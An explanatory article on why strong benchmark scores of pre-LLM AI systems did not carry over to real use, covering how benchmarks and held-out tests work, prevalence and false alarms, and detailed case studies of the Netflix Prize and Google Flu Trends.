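# When benchmark success did not carry over to real use: AI episodes before large language models

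## What does it mean for a benchmark result to carry over to real use?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Deployment is the use of a system on real inputs, by or on real people, with consequences. Researchers, companies and journalists often treat the benchmark score, which usually comes first, as a forecast of how deployment will go. Between about 2006 and 2021, that forecast was wholly or partly wrong in several well-known cases. Systems for recommending films, tracking flu, transcribing speech, answering questions about a text, sorting photographs, matching faces and advising doctors did well on a test, in a few cases better than people, but then disappointed in use or never came into use. All of them predate the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most did one narrow job, which makes it easier to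 measure how much the test differed from the job.

### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem that defines what the system must predict, a dataset split into a training set and a test set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Developers fit a system to the training images, which come with the right answers, then run it on the test images, which were held out of training. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images the system identifies correctly, and the leaderboard ranks all entries by it. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, which makes it a saturated benchmark, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another.

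Many benchmarks include a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items under some stated procedure. When a system equals or beats that baseline, its developers may claim human parity. The baseline depends heavily on the procedure. Specialists will score differently from hurried crowd workers, and one person will score differently from a panel's majority vote. Errors in the answer key also count against people who answered correctly.

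### Why the practice spread

The term "benchmark" came from computer purchasing. *More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts that the first benchmarks measured hardware, to help buyers choose among a growing range of machines. Pattern recognition developed something similar separately. Around 1960, several American laboratories had methods for reading handwritten characters, and each had tested only its own. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. When they ran a rival method on these characters, its accuracy was 19.6%, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported. One of the earliest uses of a shared test set was therefore to show that a good result on one set of data had not carried over to another.

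Highleyman mailed the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage, and warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his data. One recipient, Bledsoe, trained his method on samples from 40 of the writers and tested it on samples from the other 10. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

Government funding turned this habit into a system. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of selling glamour and deceit. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the leader of IBM's speech group, calls the letter's effect devastating, with most American groups leaving the field or retreating to very small problems. When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, he had to persuade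 sceptics. He adopted the Jelinek group's existing practice of comparing algorithms on fixed data with an automatic metric, and made it a contest between research groups. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, scored the results as a neutral party.

Researchers complained that the method felt like going back to kindergarten. Liberman says they came round because ready-made tasks and data made it cheaper to enter the field, groups now shared goals, and funders could see steady progress "even when no 'killer app' had yet emerged". The scores justified decades of spending before anyone had a product to judge, so from early on they stood in for usefulness. But Liberman also credits the method with a long accumulation of small improvements that made speech recognition and machine translation workable in many applications.

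*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the format spread to extracting information from messages, text retrieval, translation and telling apart the senses of a word. Some laboratories began scoring their own systems every hour. Companies adopted the format too. In October 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could improve its film recommendations by 10%, and it tracked entries on a public leaderboard.

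### What a held-out score guarantees

Take a model f and a test set of n items, each with an input x and a right answer y. The metric assigns an error ℓ to each prediction, and the benchmark reports the average:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A user wants to know the expected error, which is the average error over all the items that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make it possible to infer the expected error from the reported error. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. A system with 90% accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points on 10,000 items and about 6 on 100.

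Leaderboards make the independence condition hard to meet, because entrants can adjust a model after each score comes back. According to a Google blog post on the problem, after the first such adjustment the model depends on the test data, and its public score can keep rising while its true performance stays the same. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates a similar risk with a cartoon about jelly beans. If enough colours are tested for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual significance test by luck.

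Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only new data from the same source, not data from another hospital, year or camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The direct check for it is external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from places or times that its developers did not use.

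Freiesleben and Zezulka order the further claims people make from benchmark scores by how much they assume. The first is that a score will hold on other datasets, which requires evidence of stable performance across them. The second is that it describes performance on a general task, such as image classification, which requires an argument that the test items and the metric represent that task. The third is that somebody should act on the system's output for some purpose. This requires that the rule for turning scores into actions reflect what the user values, treat subgroups fairly and do no wider damage, and a test set contains no information on most of this.

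Model rankings tend to carry over better than scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the order of models on one image dataset largely stays the same on others, while their accuracies do not, even on similar data. A ranking is useful to a researcher choosing between two methods, but a hospital deciding whether to switch a system on needs to know how often it will be wrong there.

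### Transfer, and how it fails

Transfer is the degree to which a gain on a benchmark appears as a gain in deployment. It can fail in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

A benchmark result can fail to carry over in three ways. First, the system may score lower on real inputs, for example by labelling 95% of test items correctly but only 80% of those that arrive in use. A retest on fresh data will reveal this. Second, the score may hold while the wanted outcome does not improve. A program could detect a disease as accurately in the clinic as it did in the test and still leave patients no better off, because their doctors had already noticed the disease or because no treatment followed. Finding this out requires comparing what happens to people with and without the system. Third, nobody may adopt the system, perhaps because the gain is too small to justify the engineering cost or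 because the product has changed since the test was designed. There is then no deployment data that could contradict the benchmark score.

Five causes account for most of these failures:

- The inputs in use differ from those in the test, which does special damage to a system that relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.
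- The metric is a proxy, a quantity that developers score because it is easy to measure, in place of the outcome they want.
- The human baseline is weak, so that beating it shows less than "human parity" suggests.
- The developers chose the model in hindsight, after trying many candidates against the same data.
- The people and workflow around the system determine what its output achieves; a correct alarm helps only if someone who can act on it sees it in time.

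### From a score to an alarm

Many systems output a number, such as the probability of disease or the similarity between two faces. To act on the number, someone must choose a threshold above which the system flags a case. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which is what the person responding to the flags experiences.

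Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Suppose an alarm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its developers tested it on records in which one patient in five had the condition, and a hospital then uses it on wards where one in a hundred does.

| | Test records | Hospital wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 2,000 | 100 |
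| True alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 800 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |

The system has not deteriorated. It catches nine cases in ten in both places, but on the wards healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, and a tenth of that large group swamps the true alarms. With prevalence p, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

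The hospital could raise the threshold. If that brought specificity to 99% and sensitivity down to 50%, the wards would get 50 true alarms and 99 false ones. About a third of the alarms would be real, but the system would miss half the patients.

Developers often report AUC ("area under the curve") because it does not require them to pick a threshold. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also does not depend on prevalence, so the alarm would have the same AUC in both columns as long as the sick and the healthy patients resembled those in the test. This makes AUC convenient for comparing models, but a ward manager can learn almost nothing from it about how many false alarms to expect.

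### Early warnings

The statistician David Hand made several of these points before most of the disappointments. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argued that much of the apparent advance in classification methods would vanish in practice. He took ten datasets at random from a large body of published comparisons. On each, he compared the best published result with linear discriminant analysis, a 1936 method that separates classes with a flat boundary, and with the crude rule of assigning everything to the most common class. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over the crude rule.

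On the image segmentation data, the crude rule erred 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over the crude rule, but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. Hand accepted this, but argued that a difference of a few cases in a hundred is small enough that changes in the problem could cancel it out.

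In an example from a bank's loan records, Hand built a linear rule and a more elaborate tree model on every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to other customers in order of arrival, up to the 60,000th. The tree had the lower cost of errors at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank would not have known how the first 5,000 had turned out, and could not have built the tree, until about that time. Hand calls this population drift, which is distribution shift over time. He also describes a shift caused by selection. A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted, and they are a distorted sample of the people who will apply next.

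Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that methods can be overhyped and still represent important progress, since the early gains are the easiest to make. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances. He also accepted Friedman's example of a program that reads zip codes, where he supposed the inputs stay much the same from year to year. Much of their remaining disagreement was about how much a given problem changes between testing and use, which is an empirical question. Handwritten digits hardly change, whereas the mix of loan applicants shifts with prices, advertising and the economy.

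In computer vision, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) showed that well-known image collections had recognisable biases. A simple classifier trained to guess which of twelve collections a picture came from was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance, although the makers of most of the collections had aimed for a varied sample of the visual world. Even with pictures cropped to show only cars, a classifier could tell five collections apart 61% of the time, against 20% for chance. Caltech-101 leaned towards side views, and ImageNet leaned towards racing cars.

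They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. Average performance was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. The drop varied widely. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 had the best score on its own collection, 96.9%, but averaged 26.7% on the others, whereas the one trained on PASCAL VOC scored 35.2% on its own and averaged 32.6% on the others. Choosing by the same-collection score would have meant picking the classifier that lost the most performance on other collections. These figures are weak evidence of how large the drop would be in any actual use, because the classifiers used the standard methods of 2011 with small training sets, and all the test images came from research collections rather than from places like a street or a shop.

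Torralba and Efros suspected several sources of bias. Collectors prefer certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and annotators disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. They thought the pictures without the object received the least attention. A car detector learns partly from examples of things that are not cars, and each collection offers only a small sample of those. When they kept the cars from one collection but drew the non-cars from all six, performance fell by about 20% on three of the popular collections.

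## Why did Netflix not use the algorithm that won its prize?

Netflix put two algorithms from a 2007 contest entry into its live service, but it did not install the blend of hundreds of models that won the $1 million prize in 2009. Its engineers said that the extra accuracy did not justify the work and that the company no longer relied mainly on predicting ratings.

### The contest

In 2006 Netflix rented DVDs by post, and its customers rated films from one to five stars. Its program Cinematch used those ratings to predict how each customer would rate other films. On 2 October that year the company released about 100 million ratings, given by 480,189 customers to 17,770 films, and offered $1 million for predictions 10% more accurate than Cinematch's. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) points out that almost 99% of the possible pairs of customer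 and film had no rating.

The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a miss in stars:

RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)²]

Suppose a program predicts 3.5, 2 and 4.5 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 4, 2 and 3. The errors are 0.5, 0 and 1.5 stars, and their squares are 0.25, 0 and 2.25. The mean of the squares is 0.83, and its square root is 0.91. The average error is 0.67 stars, but squaring makes the one large error account for 90% of the sum of the squares.

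Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the data that decided the prize, so the target, 10% lower, was 0.8572.

*The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes how Netflix built the test. Netflix set aside each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for customers with short histories, and split these 4.2 million ratings at random into three sets. The probe set included the actual ratings, so teams could check their own predictions. The quiz and test sets were mixed together, with the ratings withheld. Teams submitted predictions for both, and a public leaderboard showed only the quiz score. The test score, which decided the prize, stayed secret, so a team would gain nothing by tuning its model to the leaderboard.

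The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, scored 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. Cinematch also did slightly worse on the test set, so the team's improvement over it was about 10.1% on both. Overfitting to the leaderboard therefore does not explain why Netflix did not use the winning algorithm.

The team submitted its entry on 26 July 2009 and scored 0.8567, an official improvement of 10.06%. Twenty minutes later a rival called The Ensemble, a merger of many teams, submitted an entry with the same score. To six decimal places the scores were 0.856704 and 0.856714, but the rules counted only four, so the two tied and the earlier submission won.

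### How the winning entry worked

The simplest component was a baseline that ignored individual taste. In Koren's example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a customer called Joe gives 0.3 less than average. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

Matrix factorization added a model of each customer's taste. It gives every customer and every film a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's memoir (Sill, 2010), illustrates this with four traits: sex, violence, humour and music. A customer whose preferences are 2, 1, 3 and 5 and a film that scores 2, 5, 1 and 1 give (2×2) + (1×5) + (3×1) + (5×1) = 17 out of a possible 100, which is a poor match. In practice the program finds the traits itself by adjusting all the numbers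 until the totals reproduce the known ratings, and some of the traits happen to make sense to people. One had teen comedies at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other.

Restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, were another approach to the same task. Teams then blended their models by training a further model to combine the separate predictions. Koren's team used a long series of small decision trees for this, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

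A model that predicts ratings badly by itself can still improve a blend if its mistakes differ from those of the other models. Sill's favourite example was a model that used only the day of the week, which helped because customers gave lower ratings on Mondays. Koren found that fine-tuning any single model did not really improve the final result.

Progress became very slow. Sill's team offered new members a share of the prize worth almost $7,000 for each 0.0001 reduction in the team's root mean squared error (RMSE). Feuerverger and colleagues think that a 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could do with this data, because people do not rate films consistently.

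### What Netflix adopted

Netflix also offered yearly Progress Prizes of $50,000. BellKor, then three researchers from AT&T, won the first in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account of Netflix's recommendation system from inside the company, says the entry combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. The team handed over its code, and Netflix picked the two best algorithms. Matrix factorization alone had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.8914, a restricted Boltzmann machine had 0.8990, and a simple blend of the two had about 0.88. The blend was roughly 7.5% better than Cinematch, so two algorithms achieved about three quarters of the improvement that hundreds of models eventually reached.

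Netflix had to fix two problems before it put even these two algorithms into production. BellKor had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion. The algorithms also could not adapt as customers added new ratings. Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015).

After the 2009 result, Netflix evaluated some of the new methods in the winning blend. Amatriain writes that the additional accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", and that the company's focus had by then moved beyond predicting ratings. He reports no live test of the blend, so it is unclear whether customers would have noticed a difference.

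### The cost reason and the metric reason

Having to run and maintain hundreds of models would have been a reason not to use the final blend even if RMSE had measured exactly what Netflix wanted, because its error was only about 0.025 stars lower than that of the two-algorithm blend. The 10% improvement also overstated the gain over the live service. Feuerverger and colleagues note that Cinematch normally used other customer data, which substantially improved its RMSE, and that Netflix left this data out when it set the contest's baseline.

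The contest's metric would have been a reason not to use the blend even if installing it had taken no work. Netflix wanted better recommendations and, in Amatriain's words, chose RMSE as a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate. The proxy was reasonable for a DVD business because, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain, a star rating was the main sign Netflix got that a customer had watched a disc. With streaming, the company could see what people played, when, on which device, and which recommendations they ignored. This behavior could differ from their ratings, since someone might give a war documentary five stars and still choose a sitcom on a weekday evening.

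RMSE also gives every rating equal weight, including ratings of films Netflix would never recommend to the customer who rated them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds and 10 to 20 titles, so the order of the first few titles matters much more than accuracy across the whole catalogue.

Koren's results show that an entrant could lower the RMSE a good deal without improving anyone's recommendations. He extended the baseline to account for changes over time and for the number of ratings a customer gave on the same day. It scored 0.9278 on the quiz set, compared with 0.9514 for Cinematch, and this was a quarter of the improvement needed to win the prize. Yet Koren says the model cannot produce personal recommendations, because it has no information about which films suit which people. His explanation is that people who rate many films in one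 sitting tend to pick old favourites or notorious failures, so the daily count helps to predict ratings without revealing much about taste. He still thought the work was useful, because removing such effects leaves cleaner data for the models that do capture taste.

Netflix kept using predicted ratings at first. Amatriain describes a basic ranking formula that combines a film's popularity with the customer's predicted rating, weighting each according to data on what members played. Engadget reported in June 2012 that predicted ratings, together with Netflix's other additions, had improved its rankings by more than 200% over popularity alone. The report does not separate the contribution of predicted ratings, so it does not show how much improving them would have helped.

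Netflix eventually stopped collecting the star ratings that the contest had asked teams to predict. It announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would replace them. *Netflix to Replace Star Ratings With Thumbs Up/Down*, a blog post from March 2017, quotes a report that old star ratings would still help to personalise members' profiles.

### Offline scores and live tests since the prize

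RMSE on old ratings is an offline metric, meaning it scores an algorithm on past data. An A/B test instead assigns members at random to different versions of the live service and compares what they do. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe tests that typically ran for two to six months and measured viewing and how many members kept their subscriptions. If half the members in a test keep their subscriptions, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in that share.

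Netflix therefore used offline metrics to decide which algorithms to test live, although Gomez-Uribe and Hunt admitted that the metrics predicted live results less well than they wanted. The main difficulty is that past data records responses to the old system's recommendations. If a new algorithm recommends very different films, it will score badly offline because members never had the chance to play them.

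More powerful models made the disagreement between offline and live results worse. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of Netflix's deep-learning models made large gains offline that disappeared in live tests and, in rare cases, turned into losses. One explanation it gives is that models train on short-term signals such as clicks and plays, while the company wants long-term satisfaction. A stronger model fits those signals more closely, so it can move further from the company's goal. Netflix responded by revising its metrics along with its models, and by adding some randomness to recommendations to get less biased data. The paper reports that deep learning did eventually produce large improvements both offline and live.

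Live tests also rely on imperfect proxies, because a company cannot wait years for every result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked whether 14 days of data led to the same conclusions as 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the shorter data identified only 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching on one calculation, and 65% on another. High overall agreement is easier to reach than agreement about which changes to launch, because most tests find no clear effect.

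*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives clickbait as an example of a bad proxy. People who click a lot may also be more likely to stay subscribed, but tempting everyone to click more will not make them stay. The paper uses 123 past Netflix tests to estimate how much the long-term goal would have gained under different rules for choosing winners. A rule using a new proxy metric would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33%. The evidence was fairly weak (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09), but the paper recommended the rule because the possible gains were large and the cost of introducing it was modest, and Netflix adopted it. If the estimate is right, an imperfect metric was still causing Netflix to miss a good part of its possible gains more than 15 years after the contest began.

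The most encouraging offline result comes from *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how much viewing Netflix would lose if it removed a given row of titles from the homepage. The method uses records of the probability with which the system chose each item, and gives more weight to items that it rarely showed. The estimates accounted for about 82% of the variation in the effects measured in 11 live tests that removed rows (R² = 0.82). This is good agreement on the value of existing rows, but it does not establish that Netflix can predict offline how people will respond to a new algorithm.

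Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the underlying problem remains. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, which analyses an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers, describes plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention. *Evaluating for the long term*, a review of industry practice, says short-term measures may mislead for new products and radical changes to existing ones. Netflix's move from DVDs to streaming was such a change.

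### Was the prize wasted?

Netflix never used the algorithm that won its $1 million prize, but it did use algorithms from the contest's first year. The popular version of the story leaves out the earlier algorithms. The newsletter Normcore Tech calls it ironic that "the winning solution was never implemented", and FlowingData (2012), a blog about data, carried the story under a headline about the algorithm that never went to production. One of FlowingData's readers pointed out that Netflix did use the first-year algorithms.

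The value of the two algorithms Netflix adopted is harder to establish. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that personalisation and recommendations together save Netflix more than $1 billion a year, mainly by keeping subscribers, but that figure covers the whole system and years of work after the contest. Neither they nor Amatriain isolate the two algorithms' effect on viewing or cancellations. Netflix did consider the algorithms worth rebuilding for a much larger dataset, and it kept them for years.

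Matrix factorization adapted better to the streaming business than restricted Boltzmann machines did. Steck and colleagues found restricted Boltzmann machines unstable to train and hard to adapt to tasks other than predicting ratings. When the only data was which members had watched what, deep learning struggled to beat well-tuned simpler methods, including matrix factorization.

Netflix cancelled a planned second contest for fear of legal consequences after researchers argued that someone might be able to identify individual customers from the supposedly anonymous ratings.

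Netflix awarded $50,000 to the entry it used and $1 million to the final blend, which it did not use. The $1 million prize was on offer from the first day and helped attract more than 50,000 contestants, so it makes little sense to treat it as the price of the final blend alone.

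## Why did Google Flu Trends overestimate flu?

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated how much flu there was in a place from how often people there searched Google for certain phrases. From 2011 its estimates were too high because people were making those searches more often without being ill more often, and Google did not refit its formula between September 2009 and August 2013. Google blamed alarming news coverage for the extra searches, while its best-known critics mainly blamed changes to the search engine. Nobody outside Google could settle the matter because the company kept the list of phrases secret.

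Like the winning Netflix entry, Google Flu Trends did well on unseen data, but Google put its model into public use, where it did not stay accurate.

### How Google built the model

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes the weekly share of doctor visits that involve an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Its figures came out one to two weeks late, and Google wanted to estimate the same share within about a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the method.

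The team took the 50 million most common US searches from 2003 to 2008. They divided each search's weekly count in a region by all the searches made there that week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not distort the numbers. They then tested each search alone as a predictor of the CDC's figure in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million models in all. For each region, they fitted a model to 96 of the 128 weeks of data, checked it on the other 32, and rotated the weeks until each had been used in a check. A search scored well if its estimates had a high average correlation with the CDC's figures. Correlation is 1 when two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they show no such pattern.

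Next, the team added the top-scoring searches together, one at a time. The total matched the CDC's figures best with 45 searches. The 81st on the list was "oscar nominations", and adding it made the match much worse. Finally, they fitted one formula to all 1,152 regional figures (128 weeks × 9 regions):

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 searches' combined share of all searches, β₀ and β₁ are the two fitted coefficients, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Using it keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%.

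The formula's average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.90 on the data used to fit it and 0.97 on 42 later weeks that the team had not used in any earlier step.

### Fifty million candidates and four winters

Google Flu Trends risked overfitting when the team picked 45 searches out of 50 million, before fitting the final formula. The formula itself has only two adjustable numbers and looks too simple for that.

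Suppose the flu record were a list of 20 weeks, each marked "up" or "down", and searches unrelated to flu went up or down at random. Each search would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the whole list. Among 50 million such searches, about 48 would match by luck, enough to fill Google's list. With 30 weeks, the expected number of lucky matches would drop to 0.05.

By this reasoning, the CDC's 1,152 figures would have been more than enough to rule out luck if they had been independent. On a rough calculation, the best of 50 million random series would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with 1,152 independent figures, compared with about 0.9 with 20. But the CDC's figures were far from independent. Each week's flu level is close to the previous week's, levels in different regions tend to rise and fall together, and the 128 weeks covered only four winters. Ginsberg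 and colleagues pointed out that a random search query is much less likely to match all nine regions than one. Checking all nine therefore helps to rule out luck, but it doesn't rule out searches that peak every winter for some other reason, since winter comes to all nine regions.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), the best-known critique, argues that the first model tracked the winter season as well as flu. Its example is searches about high school basketball, which matched the CDC's figures well. It says Google's engineers removed these searches, but Ginsberg and colleagues don't describe doing so. The basketball searches ranked in the top 100 but below the cutoff at 45, and all 45 chosen searches had some connection to illness.

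*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, provides better evidence for the critics' point. Searches for complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the first model's search volume, related diseases such as strep throat another 16%, and searches containing the word "flu" 2%. Most of the signal therefore came from searches for illnesses that usually accompany flu in winter, a less obvious shortcut than searches about basketball.

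Testing on the 42 held-out weeks could not reveal this, because they added little more than one ordinary winter. The CDC supplied no figures outside the flu season, so Google had never fitted or checked the formula on summer data.

### The record in use

A new flu strain, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread through the United States in spring 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared a decade of Google's estimates with official data. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues) is the Google engineers' own account of the later errors. The table shows national estimates from both papers, as percentages of doctor visits.

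| Period | CDC | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, peak week | 2.7 | 1.5 | Olson and colleagues |
| Autumn 2009, peak week | 7.7 | 7.1 | Olson and colleagues |
| Week of 1 January 2012 | 1.74 | 2.86 | Copeland and colleagues |
| Winter 2012–13, peak week | 6.1 | 10.6 | Olson and colleagues |
| Week of 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | Copeland and colleagues |

The first model missed the spring wave. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" kept pace with the CDC's figures during the pandemic, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell behind. They also suspected that people with mild symptoms were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks, which would raise the CDC's figure even if no more people were ill.

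In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches instead of about 40, fitted to data that included the spring wave. The new model tracked the larger autumn wave well nationally, so the common claim that Google missed the pandemic is true only of the spring wave.

Google Flu Trends then went from underestimating flu to overestimating it. Lazer and colleagues found that the new model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011. Olson and colleagues calculated that Google's estimate of illness above the usual seasonal level was 2.68 times the official one over the winter of 2012–13.

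Google had validated the model by measuring correlation, which does not detect this kind of error. If the official figures are 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every estimate is double the truth. In 2012–13 Google's estimates still accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in the CDC's figures (R² = 0.90). Correlation also depends on which weeks are included. For the model that failed in the spring wave of 2009, Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.29 after leaving out two weeks of intense media attention, whereas Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.91 using slightly different weeks.

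Copeland and colleagues wrote that they mainly aimed to get the start and peak of each season right, and that the number of cases was usually secondary. By Olson and colleagues' definitions, the 2012–13 estimates put the national start of the season eight weeks early and the peak three weeks late.

### News coverage or the search engine?

Copeland and colleagues concluded that heavy news coverage in 2012–13 had led worried people who were not ill to search for flu. Google had designed its filter for sudden jumps in searches to handle news spikes lasting three to seven days, but this surge lasted all season. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

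Lazer and colleagues replied that a panic in one winter cannot explain more than two years of high estimates, and that the 2009 model had worked during earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu. The model was tested on a scare outside that data only in autumn 2009.

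They thought a more likely cause was Google's constant changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting further searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up flu might now click on a suggested search for flu treatments, and Flu Trends would count the extra search as a sign of more flu. The run of high estimates began two months after the first announcement. Searches for treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from flu, also rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors.

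This evidence is circumstantial, because the critics did not know which searches the model used. They looked for likely ones with Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches matching a given data series. Google had reason to keep the model's searches secret, since traffic on one of them rose immediately when the *New York Times* printed it in 2008. Secrecy protected the model from such distortion, but it also prevented outsiders from checking Google's explanation.

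Both accounts describe distribution shift, and regular refitting is the usual remedy. Cook and colleagues had said in 2011 that Google would update the model every year. Copeland and colleagues admitted that it had not, because the 2009 version had done well in later seasons. For the week of 13 January 2013, the live model was 6.04 percentage points too high. They estimated that refitting it on data up to 2012 would have reduced the error to 3.69 points. A method called elastic net, which gives each search its own weight instead of adding them all together, would have reduced it to 1.30. An outdated fit accounts for about two fifths of that week's error, and much of the rest came from a design that let a surge in a few popular searches push up the whole total. Google compared these methods only after it knew how the season had gone.

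### Last week's official figure

Ginsberg and colleagues did not report how well the CDC's older figures alone could estimate current flu levels. Lazer and colleagues made that comparison and found that Google's average error was 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only past CDC data and the time of year. Even three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates than Google. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained information that the official data lacked.

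Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends' was 0.38. With the CDC's first-release figures, the only ones officials have at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule's estimate for the current week is also ready before that week ends, because the CDC publishes the previous week's figure on a Friday.

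The rule always lags at a turning point, but flu usually changes little from one week to the next, and last week's figure already reflects a new virus or a change in who visits the doctor. *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* objects that adaptability is different from simplicity, and that models using large datasets still have a role in forecasting. Google's history supports the distinction, since its formula had only two fitted numbers but went almost four years without an update.

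### The reappraisals

Google closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics judged the service against goals it was not designed to meet. Ginsberg and colleagues had written that it should not replace traditional surveillance. Lyn Finelli, who led flu surveillance at the CDC, said in early 2013 that she looked at Google's estimates all the time, alongside the official systems.

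Kandula and Shaman also complained that most critics compared Google with the CDC's final figures, although the CDC's first release uses incomplete reports and may be revised for weeks. Allowing for this narrows the gap, but with 2012–13 left out, Google's mean squared error was still about 2.5 times that of the first release, although Google's estimate came out almost a week earlier.

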